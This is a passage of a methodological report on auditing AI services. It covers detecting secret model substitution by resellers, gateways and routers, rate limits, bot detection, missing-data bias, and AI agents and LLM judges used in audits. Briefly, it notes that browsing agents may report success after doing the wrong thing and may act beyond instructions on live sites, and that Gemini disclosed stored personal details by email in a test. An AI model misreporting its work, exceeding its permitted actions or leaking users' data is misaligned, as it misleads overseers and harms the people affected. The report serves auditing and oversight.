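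They used the method to test 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. This is some evidence that snapshots can remain stable, although the method was set not to flag small shifts.

No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method also has limited reach, since only 23% of the endpoints accessible through OpenRouter returned probabilities.

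Users might not notice a change that these checks detect. At one provider, the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. An auditor should therefore treat a detected change as a reason to test further. If a daily check detects a change in week three of a six-week audit, the auditor can repeat some of the warfarin questions and report the results from before and after the change separately.

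### Routers

These alarms can miss a change if the service routes prompts to different models. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT may send sensitive conversations to a different model, but a check that sends only the letter "x" will never be treated as sensitive. It could show no change for months while the auditor's questions about self-harm went to a new model. The fixed probes therefore need to include questions like those in the audit.

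A router that diverts only some requests is also hard to detect with Model Equality Testing. If it sends a random share s of requests to another model, the expected test statistic is s² times its value under a complete swap. At 16%, the peak share in the Anthropic case, the statistic would be about 2.6% as large. An auditor who tested for a complete swap could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

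More requests would help if the router chose a model at random each time. If it diverted 16% of requests, the chance that a sample of 15 would include none of them is about 7%. If the router instead assigned each account to one model, the auditor would need many accounts and would have to look for clusters of answers as well as differences in averages.

### Resellers and gateways

Resellers have a clear motive to swap in a smaller model, because it costs much less to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. The study tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, mainly with LLMmap, which sends a few prepared questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

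At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps, while Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At two resellers, answers sold as GPT-5 output most closely resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. However, in four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller would be unlikely to save money with such a swap, so these mismatches may come from model names that redirect to another model or from errors by LLMmap.

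A matching fingerprint did not guarantee good answers. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through all three resellers, yet LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Either LLMmap missed a swap, or the resellers served the right model in a way that damaged its answers, perhaps by cutting them short. A benchmark can miss a swap when the two models have similar scores. One reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like the open model Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 42.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.6%.

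*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways, services that offer many companies' models through one API. Its tool, GateScope, sends 55 questions: 15 on competition maths, 10 on graduate-level science, 15 on recent events and 15 on geography. The model has to list its reasoning steps and give a final answer in a fixed format. GateScope records features such as the number and length of the steps and whether the answer is correct.

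To validate the tool, the researchers asked each of 24 models every question 12 times through the official APIs, collecting 15,840 answers. They trained a classifier to recognise each model from ten of the 12 answers and tested it on the other two. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications and is 1 at best, was 0.93 with all 55 questions and 0.97 with 12 selected questions. The paper says that the gateway tests used the 12 selected questions, but the percentages it reports are consistent with all 55. The classifiers also did not mistake any of five new models for one they had been trained to recognise.

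The table shows what share of answers the classifiers attributed to the advertised model.

| Advertised model | Official API | Gateways tested | Highest gateway | Lowest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 10 | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 9 | 97.1% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 6 | 96.0% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.1% | 6 | 97.1% | 58.2% |

Three of the nine gateways scored below 50% for GPT-5. One of them scored 86% for GPT-4o but only 35% for GPT-5, so testing one of a gateway's models isn't enough to show that the others are what it advertises. The percentages don't measure how many requests a gateway diverted, because a single substitute could resemble the advertised model on some questions and not on others.

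Lin and colleagues used a 25-turn chat to test for truncation, in which a gateway silently drops part of a conversation. They told the model that it was a toy expert whose favourite toy was LEGO, later changed the favourite to Transformers, and asked about both near the end. Through the official API, GPT-4o passed all three memory checks in all five runs. At one gateway, it passed the first check in only three runs, the second in one and the third in two. Either truncation or a weaker model could explain these failures. GPT-4o mini often failed the last two checks even through the official API, so its failures at gateways are weak evidence of either.

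Most gateways charged what their published prices implied, but two charged more for GPT-4o, by 7.6% and 62.8%. The calculation relied on the gateways' own token counts, which may be wrong. One gateway whose bill matched its prices reported about 365,000 output tokens, compared with 201,000 for the same conversations through the official API. Its answers may have been longer, or its count may have been too high.

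The GateScope results need independent replication. In the paper's latency tables, for each gateway and type of question, the shortest and longest response times are almost exactly the same multiple of the official API's shortest and longest times. Real measurements are unlikely to produce this pattern, which is a reason for caution about the paper's other figures too.

Newer methods test for more distinctive behaviour. *KBF* (2026) uses the wrong answers that a model repeatedly gives at the edge of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in a test on 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, but with so few controls the actual rate could be as high as 17%. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model picks when several would do the same job.

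*CertClaim* (2026) objects that existing tests usually compare a service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so an honest provider that changes its system prompt or randomness setting can appear to have substituted another model. An auditor can reduce this risk by collecting reference answers under several plausible configurations. If the service's answers differ from all of them, substitution becomes more likely, but the provider may still be using a configuration the auditor did not try.

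### When only the website is available

On a chatbot's website, the auditor usually can't select a snapshot, set the temperature or see token probabilities. The auditor also has no trustworthy reference to compare the answers with. The company's API can't serve as one, because its answers can differ from the website's even when both use the same model. So a significant result from Model Equality Testing would not show that the website used a different model.

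Lin and colleagues avoided asking the chatbot to name its model because a system prompt can easily change the reply. A model label on the page is better evidence, but it is still the company's own claim, and a label such as "Auto" would not identify the model behind a particular answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on output or style are often unreliable for detecting realistic substitutions of one model for another, because similar models can behave very alike.

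The auditor can still compare the website's answers with its earlier ones. If the auditor asks the same questions from similar accounts and repeats them enough times, Model Equality Testing can show that the answers changed between August and October, but not whether a new model caused the change.

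## How do rate limits, bot detection and failed requests distort the results?

An auditor needs thousands of requests to measure variation or detect a change in a service, but companies limit how many each account can send. They also block some automated visitors, and some requests fail for other reasons. Slow collection and missing answers can change an audit's result, and blocking can keep a service out of the audit.

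### How long the limits make an audit take

An API usually has several limits at once. According to OpenAI's guide *Rate limits*, requests per minute and tokens per minute count separately, and whichever limit an account reaches first applies. In its example, 20 requests of 100 tokens each exhaust a limit of 20 requests per minute, although they use only 2,000 of the 150,000 tokens available. If long prompts brought each request to 10,000 tokens, the same account would reach its token limit after 15 requests in a minute. OpenAI sets these limits for an organisation or project, not for each user, so an audit team can't send more requests by adding members. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* adds that some model families share one limit, so testing two related models in parallel may save no time.

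Chatbot websites usually limit the number of messages per period. Wang and colleagues set their own cap of 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. Their nine benchmarks contain 1,458 prompts, or 7,290 over five runs. At 50 queries an hour, testing one system takes about 146 hours, or six days without a break. An API account with a limit of 20 requests per minute could finish in about six hours. The collector also paused for two hours whenever it reached a company's limit, time in which it could have sent up to 100 queries.

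Wang and colleagues don't state whether the cap applied to each account, but their schedule suggests that it did. On 21 and 22 May, they sent Claude Opus 600 prompts five times each, a total of 3,000 queries in at most 48 hours. A single shared cap would have allowed only 2,400. With separate caps, the three Claude accounts would need about six days to query all three Claude systems. The study ran from 6 March to 24 May, so the cap explains only a small part of its length.

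The 400-hour memory audit by Jarin and colleagues took two months because of usage limits and other constraints, so the collector ran for only about 27% of that time.

Plan quotas can make an audit's duration hard to predict. OpenAI estimates that a standard ChatGPT Business seat allows between 5 and 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra per five-hour window in its Work and Codex tools, depending on the task. One run of 1,458 prompts would take about a week at 45 messages per window and two months at 5.

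A limit can also distort the data without stopping the audit. In mid-2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT Plus subscribers send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, then switched their chats to a smaller "mini" model until the limit reset. An auditor who sent 200 questions within three hours would have received 200 answers, the last 40 from the smaller model. If the full model gave the bleeding warning in 92% of answers and the smaller one in 80%, the auditor would have reported about 90% for the full model. If every run used the same order, the same 40 questions would have gone to the smaller model each time, and the auditor might have concluded that the chatbot handled those subjects badly.

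Such figures soon go out of date. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Limits 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that by September OpenAI listed everyday text chats as unlimited, subject to guardrails against abuse. An auditor may still trigger those guardrails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* states that the company may temporarily restrict an account to prevent misuse and will inform the user. Auditors should therefore save the published limits on the test dates and the model label beside every answer.

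### How websites recognise automated visitors

Websites use bot detection to stop spam, fraud and heavy scraping, and an audit program can look much like the visitors it is meant to block. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how well bot detection works. They built websites with different defences and visited them by hand and with 12 tools: three simple download programs, three frameworks for scripted browsers, and six AI agents. The tests covered 1,449 visits in January and February 2026.

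The researchers then trained a classifier on 80% of the recorded visits and checked whether it could identify the tool or human behind each remaining visit. They left out the download programs, which had made too few visits. The table shows how often the classifier was right.

| Evidence | What the website can see | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The visitor's address and the operator of its network | 59.6% |
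| Encrypted connection | The encryption methods that the visitor's software offers | 45.4% |
| IP address and connection | Both of the above | 80.6% |
| Browser | Details such as version, screen size and permissions | 93.1% |
| All three | Everything above | 99.3% |

The classifier would probably make more mistakes on a real website. All the human visits came from the researchers' two Linux laptops, and the classifier was trained on other visits by every tool it had to identify. A public website gets visits from a much wider variety of people and devices, and from tools the classifier wasn't trained on.

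Fayolle and colleagues found that every tool they tested left recognisable traces, but some agents still got through all the defences. Features meant to disguise automation often made it easier to detect. One agent solved a verification puzzle with one language model and failed with another, so an auditor who changes the model behind an AI agent may also change which websites the agent can reach.

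A service can block a client without explicitly refusing it. One verification service left ChatGPT's agent on a verification page indefinitely. A program that only measured waiting time would have recorded a timeout rather than a block.

Fayolle and colleagues lost only about 4% of their visits, 61 to blocking and three to timeouts, but 40 of the 61 blocked visits came from a single agent. An audit with a low overall failure rate can still have lost most of its answers from one service or one kind of question.

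### Which services drop out

Jarin and colleagues selected nine chatbots but audited only five. They dropped Meta AI and Perplexity because both removed their memory features during the study, Grok because its bot detection prevented reliable automation, and Mistral because a free account could send only about 25 messages a day. The audit came to about 13,000 turns per service. Even if only half of those were the user's messages, sending them to Mistral from one free account would have taken about 260 days.

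Lipphardt and colleagues could not use a scripted browser to submit questions to the chatbot websites. The message they received cited protection against denial-of-service attacks, which overload a site with traffic. They instead entered all 200 website prompts by hand, which may be why they collected only one answer to each.

Manual entry is slow but can work for a small audit. At one minute per question, the 7,290 questions that Wang and colleagues put to each system would take a person about 122 hours, or three working weeks.

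These cases are too few to show that the best-defended services receive the fewest audits. If that pattern holds, published averages describe the services that are easiest to automate. Readers may also assume that a company missing from the results has no problem, when nobody was able to check. A company could avoid an unfavourable comparison by tightening its bot detection, even if it only wanted to stop spam. Because companies have ordinary reasons like this for strong defences, those defences are not evidence that a service behaves badly.

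An auditor can at least list the services that dropped out and explain why, as Jarin and colleagues did. A small manual sample would add some evidence. If 10 of 100 questions entered by hand get harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 17%, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish the service from one with a rate of 2%.

### Refusals, filter messages, timeouts and blocks

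Refusals count as data and collection failures count as missing data, but some cases are harder to classify. The table gives workable rules.

| What the program finds | Likely cause | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that declines to help | The model refused | Data, as a refusal |
| A standard notice in place of an answer | A filter stopped the question or the answer | Data, in a category of its own |
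| No complete answer within the time limit | Heavy load, a long answer, a filter or a hidden block | Missing, unless the saved page shows a filter message |
| A puzzle, a verification page or a restricted account | The website suspected automation or misuse | Missing |
| A notice about too many requests | The account reached a rate limit | Missing |
| An answer labelled with a smaller model | The account used up its allowance for the main model | Data about the smaller model |

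Requests blocked by filters need their own category because filters respond to the content of the question. Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to use Gemini as one of their LLM judges, but its API blocked every request to judge moderation and cited safety reasons. If the log had recorded only "no answer", the blocking would have looked like a technical fault.

A refusal also differs from a reply that the information is unavailable. Jarin and colleagues separated the two, flagging a reply as a refusal if it withheld personal details for privacy, safety or policy reasons. The share of replies that withheld the details for any reason rose from 68.4% with saved memory intact to 85.8% after it was fully deleted. The researchers warn against reading the rise as stricter refusal, because a chatbot may have nothing left to disclose after deletion.

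The scoring rule can matter as much as the category. On AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of expert facts, Wang and colleagues left out replies that did not attempt an answer. Suppose a model answers 40 of 200 questions correctly and 80 wrongly, and doesn't attempt the other 80. It answered 20% of the questions correctly but would score 33% under this rule. Wang and colleagues do not report how many replies they removed.

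### What the missing answers could change

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prompts and 100 of them fail. Of the 900 answers, 90 are harmful, so the observed rate is 10%. If none of the missing answers would have been harmful, the rate for all 1,000 prompts is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. If all of them would have been, it is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. In general, with N prompts, h harmful answers and m failures, the rate lies between:

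h / N and (h + m) / N

The width of this range equals the share of prompts that failed, so sending 10,000 prompts would not narrow it if 10% still failed. The range also leaves out sampling error. If the 1,000 prompts are a random sample of a larger set, including that error widens the range to about 7% to 22%.

The observed 10% is a good estimate only if failures are unrelated to harm, which the auditor can partly check by comparing failure rates across subjects. Suppose 200 of the prompts concern self-harm and account for 80 of the 100 failures. Of the 120 self-harm answers received, 36 were harmful, or 30%. Of the 780 other answers, 54 were harmful, or about 7%. If the missing answers on each subject resemble those received, the overall rate is about 11.5%. The observed rate is lower because most of the failures were on the riskier subject.

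Missing answers can also make it unclear which of two services has the higher rate of harmful answers. The first service's rate is 10% among the answers it returned, but could be anywhere from 9% to 19% across all requests. A second service with no failures and a rate of 12% could therefore be better or worse than the first.

The same calculation works for missing services. The five chatbots in the memory audit stored 48.9% of the personal attributes on average. Including Grok and Mistral would have put the average for all seven between about 35%, if those two had stored none, and about 64%, if they had stored everything.

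### Why retrying biases the rate

It may seem better to retry each failed request until an answer arrives. This is safe only if harmful and harmless answers fail equally often. Let p be the true rate of harmful answers, a the share of harmful answers that fail, and b the share of harmless ones that fail. A program that keeps trying will record a harmful rate of:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

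If a and b are equal, the recorded rate is p. Suppose instead that 10% of answers are harmful, and a filter cuts off half of those midway, which the program mistakes for stalled pages. Then a is 0.5, b is 0, and the recorded rate is 5.3%. The bias can also go the other way. If the program loses no harmful answers, but one in five careful answers is so long that it times out, the recorded rate is 12.2%.

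Retries also hide the problem, because the final file has no gaps. In the filter example, a program that tried each prompt only once would record 5% harmful answers, 90% harmless ones and 5% failures. The bounds would then be 5% and 10%, a range that includes the true rate.

The collector built by Wang and colleagues resubmitted stalled questions, so their files contain 102,048 of a possible 102,060 responses. But the paper does not report how many of these came from a second attempt, so readers can't tell whether slow answers differed from the rest.

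An auditor can safely retry a request that never reached the service, for instance because the login failed. For all other failures, the auditor should base the main result on the first attempt and report later attempts separately.

### Slow collection and drift

The longer an audit takes, the more likely the company is to change the service before the audit ends. Suppose the API test takes six hours and the website test takes six days. After three days, the company updates the model behind both, and the share of answers with a bleeding warning drops from 92% to 84%. The API result is 92%, but the website result is 88% because half its answers came from each version. The auditor would report a gap of 4 percentage points, even though the API and the website gave the warning at the same rate at any given time.

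Wang and colleagues avoided this by synchronising the API and website tests. However, they tested Claude Opus on BBQ, AITA and AA-Omniscience on 21 and 22 May, at least a week after finishing those benchmarks on the other six systems. An update in between could have affected Opus's ranking.

The order of the questions matters as well. An auditor who sends all five repeats of one question before moving on to the next tests each question on a particular day. If the service changes partway through, the later questions will look harder or easier than they are. Running the full set of questions five times, in a new random order each time, spreads the repeats of each question over the whole period. The auditor can then compare early and late answers to the same questions to see whether the service changed.

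## How reliable are AI models when they drive the browser or score the answers?

An AI model can operate the browser and score the answers in an automated audit. Both uses save a lot of labour, but each adds errors that an auditor could mistake for faults in the service.

### Agents as simulated users

A fixed script can type a question but can't react to what it reads, which is a problem when a service adapts to what its users have liked, opened or ignored. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to supply those reactions in an audit of the social network X in November 2024, during and just after the US presidential election. The same design could test any service that adapts to an account, including a chatbot.

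The researchers wrote 14 personas, using US census data and a Pew Research Center survey that sorts Americans into nine political types. Each persona was a prompt that gave GPT-4o an age, gender, race, education, home city and set of political views. Whenever X showed an agent a post, GPT-4o chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account had eight sessions of about ten minutes a day. Half were on the For You feed, which X's algorithm selects, and half on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

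If X shows older and younger people different posts, it may be responding to their age or to what they tend to like. Comparing real users can't easily separate the two explanations, because age and behaviour change together. Auditors can separate them by giving agents the same prompt and changing the trait that each agent's account shows X.

One persona, for example, was a woman under 30 from Massachusetts. Some of her accounts gave X a birth date that matched her age, while others gave the birth date of someone between 50 and 64. GPT-4o acted as the young woman in both groups. Other accounts displayed a man's name or connected through an internet address in California. For persona p and displayed change k, the effect is:

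τ(p, k) = E[Y | C = k, π(p)] − E[Y | C = 0, π(p)]

E is an average, and Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts. C is the version of the account, with 0 for the unchanged one, and π(p) is the persona's fixed behaviour. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, a difference too large to be chance suggests that X is responding to the displayed trait. The formula also includes knock-on effects. If X shows the "older" accounts different posts, the agents will react to those posts, and the feeds may diverge further.

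Morosini and colleagues write in their abstract that they deployed 1,120 agents, but according to an appendix they set up only 826 accounts, because the others failed verification. That left about 15 accounts per persona and version instead of 20. The failure rate was 32% for accounts with a changed location and 22% for those with an unchanged one. They argue that these failures can't bias the results, since all accounts in a group behave alike. However, the accounts had different internet connections, and X may have rejected accounts on some kinds of connection more often than others.

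The agents recorded over 200,000 posts. The table shows how much more or less common each type of post was in the For You feed than in the Following feed.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
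| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |

These changes are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Across all personas, every change was statistically significant except the one for left-leaning posts. The breakdown by politics is less certain because it is based on eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, so one unusual persona could shift the average.

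The displayed traits had little effect on average. Of 18 tests across all personas, two were significant, and neither stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to the same trait in different directions for different users, but they call this part of the analysis exploratory.

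Finding more effects than chance would predict is suggestive, but the tests overlap, since a right-leaning post is also a political one. The researchers could have accounted for this by shuffling the account versions within each persona many times and counting how often 26 or more effects appeared. One persona also served as an accidental control. Changing its location should have had no effect, because both of its locations were in California and the researchers matched internet addresses only by state.

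### Do the agents need to behave like people?

The GPT-4o agents probably didn't use X as people do. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6%, and followed only 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. Their prompt told them to react to at least one post in five. X's algorithm adapted to this behaviour, so it may have produced feeds that no real user would get.

Morosini and colleagues reply that their agents don't have to imitate people faithfully, as long as they behave the same way across a persona's accounts and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. If GPT-4o's habits shift both groups' results by the same amount, subtracting one group's results from the other's removes the shift. The researchers accept that those habits may have affected how strongly the For You feed amplified some posts.

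This reply works only if the agents' habits have the same effect whatever trait the account displays. If opening many replies adds two percentage points of toxic posts for every account, the comparison between ages is still correct. But X might show more toxic posts only to older accounts that open many replies. The agents would then detect an effect that most older users never experience. This possibility is harder to dismiss because the researchers conclude that the effects depend on the persona. Their design can show that X responds to a displayed age, but measuring how much this affects real users would require data from real users.

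An auditor could use the same design to test whether a chatbot gives different medical advice to accounts with different birth dates. However, a chatbot's user has to write messages, which the agents on X never did. An agent with the persona of a 75-year-old might mention her age while asking about warfarin, and the chatbot could then disregard the birth date on the account. The auditor should leave age out of the persona or write the messages in advance.

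### Agents as inspectors

An agent can also inspect a website and report its problems. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested this on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. California law lets people ask a broker what information it holds about them. The agent used GPT-5 to control a browser. It had to find out how to make such a request and look for dark patterns, or deceptive designs, that got in the way. Human annotators examined 100 of the sites for comparison with the agent's results.

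The agent reported that it had completed the task on 95% of those 100 sites and on 89% of the other 356. These rates fell to 87% and 79% when the researchers applied a stricter check, which required the agent to report any problem, such as stopping before the last page of a form, under one of six headings. Even the lower rates may be too high, because they depend partly on the agent's own reports.

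On the completed sites, the agent's best version agreed with the annotators on 86.7% of its verdicts about whether a design was present. A program that always answered "absent" would have scored about 63%, based on the paper's figures. The table shows the results for each design. "Correct flags" is the share of the agent's reports that were right, and "cases found" is the share of the annotators' cases that it detected.

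| Deceptive design | Example | Correct verdicts | Correct flags | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | The form accepts one identifier at a time, so users have to repeat it | 96.6% | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Visual prominence | Something more eye-catching competes with the privacy controls | 95.7% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Conflicting information | Pages disagree on whether users can apply by email | 88.6% | 95.7% | 71.0% |
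| Information without context | Instructions appear only under "Contact Us" | 87.6% | 93.3% | 75.7% |
| Feedforward ambiguity | A link for access requests leads somewhere else | 86.8% | 94.1% | 76.2% |
| Creating barriers | The company demands a government ID | 86.7% | 91.3% | 85.7% |
| Privacy mazes | Several pages each contain part of the instructions | 81.8% | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Hidden information | A section that looks complete leaves out a way to apply | 69.9% | 85.0% | 40.5% |

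The agent did best when a single page contained all the evidence, and worst when it had to combine information from several pages or notice that something was missing.

These figures probably overstate how well the agent would do on new sites, because the researchers took many of the examples in its prompt from the same 100 sites and also used those sites to choose the best of four prompts. A prompt with no examples reached only 70.8%. Telling the model to act as a regulatory auditor, still without examples, lowered this to 63.6%, about the same as always answering "absent". Testing the final prompt on another set of hand-annotated sites would have given a fairer estimate.

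Sun and colleagues describe the agent's failures of perception, reasoning and action. It overlooked disguised links and text inside collapsed sections, and struggled to decide whether a demand for identification was a reasonable protection against fraud or an excessive burden. The researchers suspect that it lost track of earlier pages during long visits, but they did not test this separately.

The agent couldn't finish some sites. Crashes, timeouts and similar technical faults caused 27% of these failures, and security measures such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop programs, caused 26%. In another 24%, the agent found the request form but didn't reveal all of its fields. In most of the rest, it couldn't find a page or read a document.

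These missing sites may be worse than the others, because the researchers recorded a failed visit when the agent couldn't find a way to make a request, even though the company might have hidden that option. The agent reported barriers in 48.6% of completed visits to the 356 sites. It failed to complete visits to 21% of the sites, so the share of all 356 with barriers could be anywhere from 38% to 59%, even if every verdict was correct.

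### Agent or fixed script?

The agent cost about $0.52 per site, so visiting all 456 sites once would cost about $240, far less than writing a separate script for each. Scripts are cheaper when an auditor sends many questions to a few sites. If a script costs $400 to write and almost nothing to run, it becomes cheaper than the agent after about 770 visits. Wang and colleagues needed about 51,000 answers from three companies' websites, so scripts were the sensible choice.

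Scripts are also easier to repeat exactly than agents, which may take a different route on each run. Sun and colleagues do not report repeated runs with the same prompt, so their results don't show how often the agent would change its verdict on an unchanged site. An auditor could measure this by running the agent several times on a saved copy of a site.

Agents need less maintenance than scripts because they can cope with changes to a page. If a company renames a button, a script that looks for the old name will fail, while an agent can look for the new one. But agents need more checking, because an agent may do the wrong thing and report success, whereas a broken script often stops with an error.

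A chatbot audit may work best with both a script and an agent. The script can type the exact question and save the answer, and the agent can take over only when a pop-up or a changed menu blocks the script. The question's wording then stays the same in every run, and the auditor can review the few cases in which the agent intervened.

### Side effects on live websites

An agent that chooses its own steps may do something on a live website that the auditor didn't intend, such as submitting an incomplete form to a real company. Prompt instructions reduce this risk but can't rule it out, because a model may not always follow them.

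The auditor should therefore also limit what the agent can do. A separate program can block every website except the one under test, stop the agent from submitting forms, and end the session after a set number of actions. The agent should have no access to payment details or real email accounts, and a person should read its logs every day.

Sun and colleagues told their agents never to submit a request, and they did not try to get past CAPTCHAs. Morosini and colleagues cite a 2018 US court decision as legal support for their accounts. They allowed their agents only four actions and no writing, but the agents still placed about 14,000 likes on other people's posts. An agent using a customer-service chatbot could do more damage, for example by submitting a made-up complaint that staff then have to investigate.

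The chatbot under test can also take actions. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email to see whether it would share personal details stored in its memory. It disclosed them to an outside recipient in 31.9% of cases. The test used invented personas, so it did not expose any real person's details.

### How well do model scores match human scores?

Scoring thousands of answers by hand can take weeks, so many auditors use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. To check the judge, people score some of the same answers and measure how often they agree with it.

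The percentage of agreement can be misleading when one score is much more common than the other. If 95% of answers are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless will be right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two scorers would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lipphardt and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o whether pairs of Gemini answers conveyed similar information. The people and GPT-4o agreed on 80% of the pairs, but kappa was only 0.30. This implies that chance would have produced about 71% agreement, because both called most pairs similar.

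The table compares the checks in four studies.

| Study | What the model had to judge | Agreement between people | Agreement of the model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly which option or number an answer gave | Not measured; one reviewer | 98.7% of 1,280 reviewed answers |
| Jarin and colleagues | Whether a reply revealed a known personal detail | κ = 0.93 | 99% for GPT-4.1, 94% for GPT-4.1 mini |
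| Sun and colleagues | Whether a site used any of eight deceptive designs | κ = 0.52, then 0.74 after discussion | 86.7% |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | Whether two answers were similar, and which was more moderated | Not measured; two people decided together | κ = 0.04 to 0.30 |

Models clearly did better at finding facts than at judging moderation, although the percentages and kappas are not on the same scale. A model checking a reply for a known birth date has a definite answer to look for, but to judge moderation it has to decide how much caution counts as moderation, and people may disagree about that. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the human annotators chose the same moderation label for only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. The annotators rated both answers as equally moderated in 57% of the pairs, while Claude did so in 8%.

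Lipphardt and colleagues examined the cases where their evaluators disagreed most. In 54% of them, the answer combined useful information with warnings, and the evaluators disagreed about whether the warnings were moderation or helpful context. In another 43%, the answer addressed the question indirectly. Because the two annotators worked together, the study can't show whether two people working separately would have agreed with each other more than people agreed with models.

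Agreement between models doesn't show that their scores are reliable either. When GPT-4o and Claude scored the similarity of Gemini's answers, they reached a kappa of 0.85 with each other but only 0.30 with the human annotators. The two models may have shared a standard that differed from the annotators'.

An auditor can often replace a vague question with several factual ones. For example, the auditor can ask whether an answer about warfarin mentions bleeding, advises against ibuprofen, and refers the patient to a doctor or pharmacist, rather than whether it is "suitably cautious". The auditor still has to decide which of these an acceptable answer must contain, but readers can see that decision and disagree with it.

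### What high agreement can hide

The 98.7% in the study by Wang and colleagues mainly covers one kind of error, correct answers that the program marked wrong. One of the researchers reviewed answers that the program had marked wrong or could not read, taken from the lowest-scoring run for each combination of model, benchmark and access route. This review could not reveal wrong answers that the program had marked correct. The reviewer took a random sample only for AA-Omniscience, the test of expert facts, and found that the judge was wrong in 3 of 100 cases.

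The unchecked errors are probably rare in the multiple-choice tests. The model that extracted the answers received the question and the reply but not the correct option, so the answer key could not bias it toward that option. The 17 errors the reviewer found came from runs with roughly 20,000 answers in total. They are far too few to explain the 3.4-point average gap between the API and the websites.

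Even 99% accuracy can be too low when the measured rate is close to zero. Jarin and colleagues checked their judge against 500 replies that two people had labelled independently, resolving any disagreements by discussion. Claude's disclosure rate after full deletion was 0.6%, or about three replies in 500. If the judge wrongly reported a disclosure in 1% of replies that contained none, it would produce about five false positives in 500. When there are so few positive cases, a person should read them all.

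Morosini and colleagues used a small open model to label posts as political or polarising. They compared its labels with 200 human labels but do not report how often the two agreed. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much labelling errors affected the amplification results.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If an auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, it is possible to correct the measured rate. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines harmful answers that the judge caught with harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

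observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of answers as harmful. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. Of 1,000 answers, about 82 are harmful, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 harmless ones, so more than a third of the 120 flagged answers are harmless.

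The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity of 0.95 comes from 200 harmless answers that people labelled, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.97. That uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be from about 4% to 11%. If the judge had flagged only 3% of the answers, the formula would give a negative rate, because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 should wrongly flag about 5% of harmless answers. Such a judge can't measure rare harms reliably unless people check the answers it flags.

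In the data-broker audit, correcting for the agent's errors more than doubles the reported rate of hidden information. Sun and colleagues report hidden information on 21.1% of the sites that their agent completed among the 356 without human annotations. In the annotated sample, the agent found only 40.5% of such cases (its sensitivity), and the paper's figures imply a specificity of about 0.94. Correcting for both gives a rate of about 44%. The sensitivity comes from only about 42 cases, and allowing for that uncertainty alone gives a range from about 30% to 72%.

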